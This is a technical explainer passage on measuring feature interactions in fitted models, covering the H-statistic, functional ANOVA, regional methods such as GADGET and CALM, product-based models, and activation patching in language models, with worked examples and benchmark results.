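By the criterion of Friedman and Popescu (2008), two numeric features interact if

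E[(∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂)²] > 0

where E stands for the average over the distribution of inputs. The square keeps positive and negative values from cancelling.

Read literally, the criterion fails to detect interactions in decision trees and ReLU networks, because their mixed partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist. It also fails for Friedman and Popescu's own models, which are built from tree rules.

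For categorical features, the derivative criterion uses differences instead of derivatives, and the same replacement works here. The resulting test takes two random inputs as opposite corners of a rectangle, squares the four-corner difference, and averages over many such rectangles. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with independent features uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative criterion gives 0 and the average squared four-corner difference is 0.044.

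### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

People mostly use a different measure from the same paper. It starts from partial dependence, the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. For the bicycle model, setting the hour to 8 in every row of the data and averaging the predictions gives the partial dependence on the hour at 8:00. Repeating this for every hour gives a curve, PD₁, and setting two features at once gives a surface, PD₁₂.

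Shift each of these functions so that its mean over the data is zero. If the two features do not interact, PD₁₂ = PD₁ + PD₂. The H-statistic measures the departure from this equation:

H² = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂²

where both sums run over the rows of the data. A value of 0 means that the surface is the sum of the two curves. Some authors report H and others H², which can mislead, because an H of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the surface's variance.

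The H-statistic uses only predictions, so it also works for trees and ReLU networks. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the same uniform features, H² is exactly 0.2.

The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* notes that the calculation can take 2n² predictions for one pair of features when the data have n rows. For the 17,379 rows of the bicycle data, that is about 600 million predictions. Using a random sample of rows needs fewer predictions but makes the result vary from run to run.

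### Functional ANOVA

The functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, explains what H² measures. It splits a function of two features into four parts:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

If the features are independent, f₀ is the average prediction, f₁ is f₀ subtracted from the average prediction at each value of x₁, and f₂ is the same for x₂. The remainder, f₁₂, is the pure interaction. With more features, there is one part for every subset, so ten features give 1,024 parts.

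The pure interaction averages to zero over x₂ at every value of x₁, and over x₁ at every value of x₂. It is therefore uncorrelated with f₁ and f₂, which are also uncorrelated with each other, and the variances add up:

Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + Var(f₁₂)

In this two-feature case, H² is Var(f₁₂) divided by Var(f). The average squared four-corner difference is 4 · Var(f₁₂), so the two measures agree on whether an interaction exists. Gao and Sun (2026) prove in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that, for functions on a grid, the variance of the pure interaction equals the mean squared error of the closest additive function.

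Now let f be x₁ + x₂, plus 1 when both features exceed 0.95, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Write I₁ for a variable that equals 1 when x₁ exceeds 0.95 and 0 otherwise, and I₂ for the same with x₂. The extra term is I₁I₂, and the pure interaction is

f₁₂ = (I₁ − 0.05)(I₂ − 0.05)

Its variance is (0.05 × 0.95)², or 0.00226. Each feature's own effect has a variance of 0.0858, so

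H² = 0.00226 / (0.0858 + 0.0858 + 0.00226) = 0.013

The additive part, x₁ + x₂, ranges from 0 to 2, and the interaction adds 1 to predictions in the corner, half of that range. Only 0.25% of inputs fall in the corner, so the closest additive function has a root mean squared error of 0.0475 overall, despite an error of about 0.90 in the corner. If the corner started at 0.99 instead of 0.95, H² would drop to 0.0006, although the extra term would still add 1.

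*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) describes a small neural network for use in climate models. It reports H values from 0.04 to 0.18 for six pairs of features and concludes that the network's predictions are mainly additive. This is right as a statement about variance, since even the largest H value corresponds to about 3% of the variance. However, the corner function above has an H of 0.11, so values in this range do not rule out a large interaction under rare conditions.

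### Interactions that the averages hide

The product x₁x₂, with independent features centred on zero, is the opposite case. Averaging x₁x₂ over either feature gives zero, so both partial dependence curves are flat. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although the features interact on every open region. The H-statistic detects this interaction. The surface PD₁₂ is x₁x₂ itself, so all of its variance comes from the interaction and H² is 1.

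A third feature can hide the interaction from the H-statistic too. Consider

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over x₃ removes the last term, so PD₁₂ is x₁ + x₂ and H² for x₁ and x₂ is 0. The average squared mixed partial derivative is the average of x₃², which is 1. Friedman and Popescu's statistic for this pair therefore misses an interaction that their criterion detects.

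They also define a statistic for the interaction between one feature and all the others together, and another for three features at once. Both equal 1/3 here. But their suggested procedure uses three-way tests only after pairwise tests show that a feature interacts with at least two others. In this example, it would detect that x₁ interacts with other features but would not identify any of them.

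### Changing the distribution of inputs

The same function can have very different scores on different data. The features in the table are independent. They are uniform over the stated range in the first three rows and have variance 1 in the last three.

| Function | Distribution of each feature | H² |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, plus 1 if both exceed 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂, plus 1 if both exceed 0.95 | 0 to 1 | 0.013 |
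| x₁ + x₂, plus 1 if both exceed 0.95 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.29 |
| x₁x₂ | mean 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | mean 1 | 0.33 |
| x₁x₂ | mean 3 | 0.05 |

In the first three rows, the score changes because the data cover more or less of the corner. In the last three rows, it changes even though the mixed partial derivative of x₁x₂ is 1 everywhere, so its average square stays the same. When the features are far from zero, each has a large average effect of its own, and the interaction makes up a smaller share of the total.

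A low H² on one data set therefore does not guarantee that the same model will have a low H² on another. If the model is used on a population where a rare combination of feature values has become common, its interactions need to be measured again.

### Correlated features

Partial dependence varies features separately, even if they always move together in the data. Suppose x₂ is a nearly exact copy of x₁, and a model computes |x₁ − x₂|. Its prediction is close to zero for every real input. But calculating PD₁ at 0 means setting x₁ to 0 in every row, including rows where x₂ is near 1. The resulting curve varies much more than the model's predictions on real data. The denominator of H² is then almost zero while the numerator is not, so H² can be far above 1. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compares H² with an importance measure built into its own model, and notes that partial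 dependence is unreliable when features are highly correlated.

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA for dependent features. The parts still add up to f, but they must satisfy a weaker condition. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states that each part must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. The interaction f₁₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other. If they are, their variances don't add up to the variance of the additive part, f₁ + f₂.

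The parts are also harder to compute. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) shows that finding them requires solving a coupled system of equations for the parts together.

For x₁x₂ the equations have a simple solution when the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each feature now has an effect of its own,

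f₁(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1) / (1 + ρ²)

and likewise for x₂. The pure interaction accounts for 100% of the variance when ρ is 0, 36% when ρ is 0.5, and 1.1% when ρ is 0.9. The identity

x₁x₂ = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2

shows why. The first part is additive, and the second is small when the features are nearly equal.

In all three cases H² is 1, because partial dependence pairs each value of x₁ with every observed value of x₂. Hooker's version describes the model on inputs like those in the data, where x₁x₂ is almost additive if the correlation is high, while H² also includes combinations that rarely occur.

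With three or more features, two interaction parts can also be correlated, positively or negatively. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that such scores mix synergy (joint effects of the features) with redundancy (information the features share).

### Tests with known answers

Friedman and Popescu tested the H-statistic on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the target. The target contained a three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃, a two-way interaction between x₄ and x₅, and separate effects of x₆, x₇ and x₈. The noise had half the standard deviation of the target.

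A fitted model usually has some interaction by accident, so Friedman and Popescu needed to know what scores to expect when the target has none. They fitted an additive model, created artificial targets by adding shuffled errors to its predictions, and trained a new full model on each of ten such data sets. Comparing the original model's scores with the scores from these ten models revealed the three-way and two-way interactions, and no others among the features they plotted. They acknowledge that strong and absent interactions are seldom so easy to tell apart in real targets.

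Gao and Sun ran a harder comparison on 12 functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions for each. They ranked all pairs of features by several scores and counted how many truly interacting pairs were in the top 15. Their own score, the unnormalised strength, is essentially the square root of the numerator of H², averaged over a grid of 12 values per feature.

| Score | Fitted model | True pairs in the top 15 |
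|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised strength | Boosted trees | 88% |
| TreeSHAP | Boosted trees | 87% |
| H² | Boosted trees | 48% |
| Unnormalised strength | Neural network | 95% |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 94% |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 67% |

TreeSHAP computes scores based on Shapley values from the structure of the trees, and Neural Interaction Detection infers interactions from a network's weights. Gao and Sun also ran published implementations of other methods. Three more scores based on Shapley values, Faith-Shap, SHAP-IQ and TreeSHAP-IQ, reached 56%, 72% and 87%, respectively. Archipelago, which builds on the single-input detector ArchDetect, reached 77%.

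H² did badly because of its denominator. Gao and Sun illustrate this with a model close to

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.001x₃x₄

where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. For x₁ and x₂, H² is 1/101, because the large effect of x₁ dominates the denominator. For x₃ and x₄, it is 1, although their interaction is a thousand times weaker. In a sample of the runs, 88% of the false pairs that H² put in the top 15 joined two features that had no effect on the target.

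The comparison is somewhat unfair to Friedman and Popescu, who advise testing only features that matter to the model overall. Doing so would probably have removed most of those pairs. To find influential interactions, they also suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions. All pairs would then have the same denominator, so they would rank much as they do by unnormalised strength.

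A ranking of pairs gives no cutoff for which ones to keep. Gao and Sun's full method, LENS, trains a second model on separate data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the same pattern with a strength of at least 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. On ten benchmark functions, LENS with boosted trees returned no false pairs and found 62% of the true ones. H² with a significance test found 96% of the true pairs, but 72% of the pairs it returned were false.

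Most of the pairs that LENS missed were weak on average. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 fell below the 2% floor, and 38 of those belonged to terms with three or more features, whose pairwise interactions can partly cancel when averaged over inputs. Of the 64 pairs above the floor, LENS found 91% with boosted trees and all with a neural network.

The floor would also exclude some interactions that are strong but rare. If the corner in the earlier example started at 0.995, the interaction's strength would be about 1.2% of the standard deviation, although it would still add 1 to the predictions in that corner. The grid also misses any interaction that lies entirely between neighbouring grid values, since its measured strength is exactly zero.

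Correlated features caused errors even with the second model. In one design, only x₀ and x₁ interacted, but the data also contained a noisy copy of each, with a correlation of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two pairs involving copies. In 56 of 60 runs with a neural network, it returned only the true pair. The extra pairs were real interactions in the fitted trees, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength.

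### Counting detections at single inputs

Another approach is to run a single-input detector at many inputs and count how often it detects each interaction. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did this with GLIDER in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*. At each input, GLIDER switches random sets of features "off", which for a numeric feature means setting it to its average value. It records the model's predictions, trains a small network to reproduce them, and infers the interactions from that network's weights.

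GLIDER was tested on models that predict clicks on advertisements, using 1,000 inputs from each of two data sets, Criteo and Avazu. The most frequent interaction appeared at 691 inputs for Criteo and 525 for Avazu. Random detections would have been unlikely to produce counts above 25 for Criteo or 71 for Avazu. The top interaction for Avazu was between a device's IP address and the hour of the day, which is plausible because the hours were in universal time and users live in different time zones.

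No one knows the true interactions in these models, so the counts do not show how many detections were correct. The comparison with chance rules out random detections but not an error that recurs at every input. Tsang and colleagues list false positives from unrealistic combinations of features as a problem for future work.

An indirect test was to add the detected combinations to other models as extra features. On Criteo, this raised one model's accuracy score from 0.8079 to 0.8097, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Avazu, no model gained more than 0.0003.

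Counting prevents interactions of opposite sign from cancelling and a few very large values from dominating the result, but it still favours interactions that occur at many inputs. In the corner example, switching features between their input values and their averages reveals the interaction only if both input values exceed 0.95. Even a perfect detector would therefore find the interaction at only about 2.5 of every 1,000 inputs, far below either threshold above.

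*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) averages Archipelago scores over a validation set instead of counting detections. It keeps the interactions whose average exceeds a threshold and trains a new network that contains only those. An interaction that scores 1 at one input in 400 and 0 elsewhere averages 0.0025, so the method keeps it only if the threshold is below that. On hospital records, leaving out the other interactions did not reduce average accuracy. A network limited to the selected interactions of up to three features scored 0.856 on the same accuracy scale, compared with 0.844 for an unrestricted network.

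### When a low score is appropriate

If the aim is to summarise how a model typically behaves, a rare interaction should count for little. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) argue that people cannot examine a separate explanation for every prediction in a large data set, and they offer additive summaries to complement those explanations. They trained additive models to reproduce the outputs of neural networks. On all five data sets, the additive models matched the networks more closely than the sum of the partial dependence curves did. For a loan-scoring network, the typical error was 1.7 for the additive model and 3.9 for the summed curves. If the features were independent, the sum of the curves would be the closest additive function, so the gap probably reflects correlated features.

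Ferrere and colleagues measured how much of the variance in fitted models' predictions can be recovered with terms that each use at most two features. For neural networks and boosted trees on six data sets, the share was between 85% and 99%. In several cases, single-feature terms alone recovered about 90%. Ferrere and colleagues caution that these results do not rule out interactions among three or more features.

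Weak interactions can also be mostly noise. On a set of 10,459 credit applications, Gao and Sun found that adding all 253 pairwise interactions to an additive model raised its prediction error on new data from 0.551 to 0.592. Adding only the pairs that LENS selected, two on average, left the error unchanged. On French motor insurance data, the pairs that LENS selected, 12 on average, gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

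The insurance data also show that a high average can come from a small part of the domain. The strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and in one run a single combination, new cars of brand B12, accounted for 64% of its squared strength. For these cars, the model predicted 2.3 times as many claims as the separate effects of age and brand would give. The second model learned nearly the same excess, which is consistent with the raw data, where new B12 cars had 0.45 claims a year and older ones had 0.08. The score ranked the right pair first, but only the table of predictions by age and brand showed which cars were responsible. An insurer can use the score to learn which features drive claims overall, but needs the table to price each policy correctly.

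## Fitted models divided into nearly additive regions

A score for a pair of features shows how strongly they interact on average, but not where in the input space they interact. Regional methods look for these places by dividing the input space into a few regions within which the features hardly interact, and drawing a separate effect curve for each region.

### Finding the regions

Partial dependence on a feature is the average of individual curves, one for each row of the data. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Subtracting each curve's mean removes the differences in height, so any remaining spread comes from interactions.

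In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues illustrate this with

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂

where each feature is uniform between −1 and 1. For a row with x₂ = 0.5, the centred curve for x₁ is 1.5x₁. For a row with x₂ = −0.5, it is 0.5x₁. The average curve is x₁, so each row deviates from it by x₁x₂, and the mean squared deviation is 1/9.

A regional method then grows a decision tree. It tries many thresholds on the other features, keeps the one that lowers the spread most, and repeats the search within each part. In this example, splitting at x₂ = 0 reduces the mean squared deviation from 1/9 to 1/36. Each further halving of the regions divides the deviation by four, but it never reaches zero because the interaction is pervasive. For a switch, where one feature turns the effect of another on or off, a single split at the right threshold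 removes all the spread.

### REPID and GADGET

REPID (Herbinger et al., 2022) finds regions for one feature at a time, so analyzing five features usually produces five different sets of regions. It also works only with partial dependence, which evaluates the model at unrealistic inputs when features are correlated.

GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) removes both restrictions. The user chooses which features to explain and which ones the tree may split on. At each step, GADGET picks the split that most reduces the sum of the explained features' spreads, so these features all share the same regions. REPID is the special case with one feature to explain and all the others available for splitting.

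GADGET accepts any measure of a feature's effect on a single row that satisfies the "local decomposability axiom". The measure must consist only of the feature's own effect and the interaction terms that include the feature. The feature's own effect is the same for every row, so subtracting the average removes it, and only interactions contribute to the spread. An uncentred curve in the example above fails the axiom because it contains x₃.

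Herbinger and colleagues prove that the centred individual curve, the Shapley value and the slope used in accumulated local effects all satisfy the axiom. Accumulated local effects is a method that averages slopes over rows close to each feature value and adds the averages up into a curve, which avoids most unrealistic inputs.

They also prove that enough splits bring the spread to zero, provided the tree may split on every feature that interacts with the features to explain. For x₁x₂ with splits on x₂ alone, however, the spread reaches zero only when all rows in each region have the same value of x₂. In practice, users stop much earlier because a long list of regions is hard to read.

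In one simulation, the target was 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ was positive and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus noise. A neural network trained on 500 observations explained 94% of the variance in new data. Its average curve for x₁ was almost flat. GADGET made one split, at x₃ = −0.003, and removed about 99% of the spread.

Correlation between x₁ and x₃ made the right split harder to find. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET split first on x₃ in all 30 runs. At 0.9, with a neural network as the fitted model, the version based on partial dependence did so in only 70% of runs, compared with 97% for Shapley values and 100% for accumulated local effects.

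In another simulation, the slope of x₁ differed across five regions defined by four features. With a boosted-tree model, the partial dependence version went beyond the first split in 90% of runs and typically found five regions. The version that computed Shapley values only once did so in 10% of runs and typically found two regions. Shapley values divide an interaction among all the features involved, so interactions among many features add little to the spread. Recomputing the values after each split raised the share of runs that went beyond the first split from 10% to 87%, but took more computation.

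### A permutation test for interactions

Even irrelevant features can have some spread in a fitted model, so Herbinger and colleagues propose a permutation test, PINT, to decide which features to include. It shuffles the target values among the rows, which destroys every real effect but keeps the correlations between features. It then retrains the model and measures each feature's spread. After 100 or 200 repetitions, a feature counts as interacting if its spread in the original model exceeds 95% of its spreads in the retrained ones.

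In one experiment, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂, and only x₁ and x₂ interacted. Without the test, GADGET also split on x₃, and sometimes on the irrelevant x₄. With the test, it split only on x₁ and x₂. The H-statistic was above zero for all four features and gave no obvious cutoff.

In another experiment, the target was βx₁x₂ plus noise. When β was zero, PINT flagged each feature in about 5% of 1,000 runs, as intended. As β grew, it flagged x₁ and x₂ almost every time and the two irrelevant features almost never.

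Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure, not a formal statistical test. Shuffling the target creates data in which no feature has any effect, whereas the question is whether the effects are additive. They show that the false alarm rate can exceed 5% if the training algorithm finds false interactions more readily in the real data than in the shuffled data, which can happen when features are strongly dependent. PINT also does not identify which features interact with each other, so that task is left to the tree.

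### Criminal risk scores and bicycle rentals

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high. The data covered 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. The features were age, number of prior crimes, type of charge, ethnicity and gender, and PINT flagged all five.

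GADGET split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four regions removed 86% of the spread. The predicted risk was high for defendants aged about 20. It fell quickly with age for those with few prior crimes, reaching a low level by 32, but fell slowly for those with more than four.

The regions also showed that predictions differed most by ethnicity and gender among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. The average curves showed only a slight difference for ethnicity and for gender. These results describe the trained model, and Herbinger and colleagues draw no conclusions about COMPAS itself.

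They also used PINT to test a random forest trained on the bicycle data, and the test flagged hour and working day as highly significant. Separate hourly curves for working days and days off follow the individual curves much more closely than the overall average does.

### CALM

GADGET explains an existing model. Conditionally Additive Local Models (CALMs), proposed in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), make predictions from the regional curves themselves:

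prediction = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ; rᵢ)

Here β₀ is a constant, the sum runs over all features, and rᵢ is the region that determines which curve to use for feature i. The values of the other features determine rᵢ. In classification, the sum gives the logit.

In a CALM, each feature has its own regions. In one fitted to the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Temperature has one curve for hours up to 6:00 and another from 7:00 onwards. Humidity has a single curve. If the features shared one tree, humidity would be split by working day unnecessarily.

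Training takes four steps:

1. Train an accurate reference model, by default one made of boosted trees.
2. For each feature whose spread is at or above the median, grow a tree on the other features. Each split must lower the spread by at least 5%, and the default depth of two allows at most four curves per feature.
3. Start with an additive approximation of the reference model and add the tree that improves it most. Repeat until no tree would explain at least another 1% of the variance in the reference model's predictions.
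4. Fit all the curves to the original data by boosting, updating each curve with only the rows in its region.

The third step prevents duplication. If hour and working day interact, both have a large spread and each one's tree tends to split on the other, so one tree is usually enough.

According to a theorem, the mean squared error of a CALM, as an approximation of the reference model, is at most the number of features times the sum of their remaining squared spreads. The proof assumes that each feature is independent of the others within its regions and that the curves fit without error. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in real data, and the algorithm reduces only an estimate of the spread in the theorem, so accuracy has to be tested.

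CALM's developers first compared three kinds of model on simulated data, with 1,000 observations of three features uniform between −1 and 1. Each target contained x₁² and one of the following interactions:

- **Case 1:** x₃ has a sine-shaped effect when x₂ is at least 0 and a cosine-shaped effect otherwise.
- **Case 2:** the same switch applies, but the sign of x₁ also changes the frequency of the waves.
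- **Case 3:** the interaction is log|x₂| · sin(πx₃/2).

The table shows R², the share of variance explained in held-out data.

| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.731 | 0.476 | 0.531 |
| Additive plus two-feature surfaces | 0.979 | 0.711 | 0.972 |
| CALM | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.958 |

The first two functions suit CALM because their interactions lie entirely on the borders between a few regions. Case 2 involves three features at once, which two-feature surfaces cannot represent. The interaction in Case 3 is pervasive, so CALM can only approximate it, which it did using four ranges of x₃, each with its own curve for x₂.

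### Hidden jumps

Within any combination of regions, a CALM is exactly additive. Its interactions are therefore all at the borders, where moving one feature changes which curve applies to another. The change in the prediction when xᵢ moves is

change along the curve of xᵢ + Σ (new curve of xⱼ − old curve of xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other features and evaluates both curves at the current xⱼ. If the move crosses no border, the sum is zero and the curve of xᵢ gives the exact answer. If it does cross one, the sum is what CALM's developers call a hidden jump, because it does not appear in the curve of xᵢ.

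In the bicycle model, changing the hour from 8:00 to 10:00 crosses no region border. The prediction falls by 353 rentals on every working day and rises by 134 on every day off, whatever the weather. The four-corner difference is −353 − 134 = −487, so hour and working day interact strongly even though each curve depends only on the hour.

Moving from 6:00 to 7:00 crosses a border at 6:30, where the curves for temperature and year both change. The predicted number of rentals therefore rises by 36 to 334 more than the hour's curve shows, depending on the temperature and the year.

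The interaction is the variation in the size of the hidden jump. If the size were constant, one could add the jump to the hour's own curve, and there would be no interaction. The effect of moving from 6:00 to 7:00 can differ by up to 334 − 36 = 298 rentals between two working days with different temperatures or in different years. A test confined to hours after 7:00 would correctly find no interaction between hour and temperature.

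The borders may also misrepresent where features interact. Suppose a CALM approximates x₁x₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, by giving x₁ one curve for negative x₂ and another for positive x₂. The best curves are −0.5x₁ and 0.5x₁. The features then interact only across the border at x₂ = 0 in the CALM, but everywhere in the true function. At x₁ = 1, moving x₂ from just below 0 to just above raises the CALM's prediction by 1, although the true function hardly changes. Moving x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9, with x₁ still at 1, raises the true function by 0.8 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

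This problem affects predictions only when the regions are part of the model, as in CALM. In GADGET, the borders affect only the explanation, and the model itself may change smoothly across them.

### Accuracy on real data

The CALM paper tests the method on 24 data sets, 14 with numeric targets and 10 for classification. It compares CALM with additive models built by boosting, with and without two-feature surfaces. In the table, a result counts as better or worse if the difference exceeds the larger of the two models' standard deviations across five test sets.

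| Comparison | CALM better | About equal | CALM worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, numeric targets | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Additive model, classification | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Model with surfaces, numeric targets | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Model with surfaces, classification | 0 | 7 | 3 |

A few regions therefore often help, but surfaces usually help as much or more. On numeric targets where unrestricted boosted trees beat the additive model, CALM typically closed 37% of the gap. Allowing only one level of splits reduced this to 17%, and allowing three levels raised it to 49%.

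On the bicycle data, the typical error was 100 rentals for the additive model, 62 for CALM, 55 for the model with surfaces and 39 for unrestricted boosted trees. Six levels of splits reduced CALM's error to 49 but gave it far too many curves to read easily. Even two levels made the hidden jumps harder to interpret, because some could go up or down, whereas with one level the jump in the hour's plot was always upwards.

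Retraining on different parts of the data usually gave similar regions. Of the 376 features in all the data sets, 77% were either split in all five refits or split in none, and 71% had exactly the same tree structure in all five. These figures somewhat overstate how stable the regions are, because "not split" counts as agreement and the method considers splitting only about half of the features.

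### Curves or surfaces

A model with surfaces adds a two-feature term for each selected pair. In the bicycle model, the hour appears in one curve and seven surfaces, so the change in the prediction between 8:00 and 10:00 on a working day is the sum of the changes in all eight terms. This sum depends on the other features and mostly lies between −430 and −257, whereas CALM gives −353 for every working day.

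The single number is easier to use, but it comes from a CALM with only one level of splits, which had a typical error of 74 rentals, compared with 55 for the model with surfaces. CALM probably leaves out some real variation. A planner may prefer its answer for a rough estimate, but the surfaces would be better for learning how the weather changes the morning peak.

CALM added about eight curves to the additive model on average, while the other model had 14 or 15 surfaces. This comparison is weak evidence of how many surfaces are necessary, because the experimenters set the number of surfaces to 90% of the number of features, while CALM's regions had to pass the tests in its training steps.

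A user study tested whether people find CALM easier to read than a model with surfaces drawn as heat maps. Twenty-five participants answered questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals, first using CALM's curves and then the heat maps. They answered 54% correctly with CALM and 34% with the heat maps. Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert, the figures were 65% and 31%.

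Most of the difference came from a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals. On that question, 40% of participants answered correctly with CALM and 12% with the heat maps. On the other question, 68% did with CALM and 56% with the heat maps. Everyone used CALM first, after a warm-up with CALM plots of a simpler model, and had no such warm-up for the heat maps. The study suggests that curves are easier to read, but two questions about one feature in one model are not enough to tell by how much.

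### Interactions that the regions miss

All of these tests measure how well a few regions describe typical inputs, but they do not rule out feature interactions within each region. In the COMPAS example, 14% of the spread remained after the last split, and the number of prior crimes still had noticeably different effects among defendants over 32.

The data may contain an interaction even when the fitted model has no regions. On data from a power plant, no tree passed CALM's tests, so CALM kept none and had the same error as the additive model, 3.65. Adding surfaces lowered the error to 3.39, so the data did contain useful interactions.

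Rare interactions are especially easy to miss. In the earlier function that adds 1 to x₁ + x₂ when both features exceed 0.99, the interaction accounts for about 0.06% of the variance. CALM requires at least 1%, so it would discard the tree.

Regions also extend beyond the data, since a condition such as "7:00 or later" covers combinations of weather and season that never occurred. A CALM is additive for those combinations by construction, but the data provide no evidence that real rentals would be. A model that GADGET explains may still contain interactions there.

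### Products instead of sums

Liu and Hiabu (2026) argue in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that sums are the wrong building blocks when interactions are strong. They note that a feature's own effect and its interactions can cancel in its Shapley value. For example, a feature's own effect on a prediction might be 1, while its interaction with another feature contributes −2. Each feature receives half of the interaction, so the first feature's Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0, which makes it look irrelevant even though it affects the prediction.

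Averaging can also hide a feature completely. Their example is

x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃)

where the features are independent and x₃ has mean −1, so the partial dependence on x₁ is exactly flat.

Adding regions reduces the spread only slowly for this function. The centred curve for x₁ in each row is x₂(1 + x₃)(x₁² − 1). Splitting at x₃ = −1 separates rows by the sign of 1 + x₃ but removes only about 20% of the squared spread. Splitting by the sign of x₂ as well gives four regions and removes about 43%. Yet the function is a product of three simple curves, which is much easier to understand than a long list of regions.

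Liu and Hiabu therefore propose Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), which builds a model in stages. Each stage subtracts one product of positive single-feature curves from another. The partial dependence of each product on a feature is that feature's curve times a constant, so averaging preserves the curve's shape. The curves must be positive because the constant could otherwise be zero, as in the example.

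In the example, the first stage showed that x₁ and x₂ control the size of the prediction and that x₃ determines its sign, which changes at x₃ = −1. This description is clearer than a flat curve but incomplete, because the true function also changes sign at x₂ = 0, and x₂ is positive in about a quarter of inputs.

Among the interpretable models compared on 27 data sets with numeric targets, TSL was the most accurate on five, an older method based on products on 13, and an additive model with two-feature surfaces on five. Each result comes from a single split into training and test data, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, models built from products can compete with those built from sums.

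Part of the case for sums comes from limitations of TSL that Liu and Hiabu acknowledge. Different products can give almost the same predictions, so refitting TSL can produce different curves. Even x₁ + x₂ takes two products to write. Liu and Hiabu also find that the additive model with surfaces remains the better interpretable choice when the problem is largely additive.

Changing the output scale sometimes removes the need to choose. For example, a social mobility data set was among those on which products did much better than sums, but it is known to be additive on a logarithmic scale, so an additive model of the logarithm might have done just as well. Taking the logarithm does not work for the example above, which has both positive and negative values.

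On the bicycle data, TSL and the additive model with surfaces were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 55.2 and 55.4 rentals. But TSL's curve for days off had morning and late-afternoon peaks left over from the working-day pattern, while the other model showed demand concentrated around midday.

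## Experiments on interaction between components of language models

The features in the models above were columns in a table. In a language model, they are more often internal variables, such as the output of an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text). Researchers can change these variables directly by activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt.

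### The two directions of activation patching

Suppose a model has to continue "After Anna and Peter sat down, Peter passed the salt to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object. Researchers score the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. They compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three different names, so that nothing in it indicates the answer.

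Patching can go in either direction between the two prompts. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, and the effect is how much the score falls. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the clean prompt, and the effect is how much the score rises.

The two effects need not agree. Write Y(c, r) for the score, where c is 1 if the component has its clean output and 0 if it has its corrupted output, and r does the same for everything that bypasses the component. The bypass includes the other heads in the same layer and the residual stream coming from earlier layers. Then

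noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the noising effect minus the denoising effect is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

This is the four-corner difference between the component and its bypass. In causal inference terms, the denoising effect is the component's "pure" indirect effect, and the noising effect is the pure effect plus the interaction.

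The integral identity for rectangles carries over to these high-dimensional variables. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. For a smooth transformer,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over a parallelogram. The corners of the parallelogram are the states of the residual stream in the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component does not change, if the bypass does not change, or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes. A small interaction may therefore mean only that the two prompts were similar.

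### How the choice of prompts affects the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

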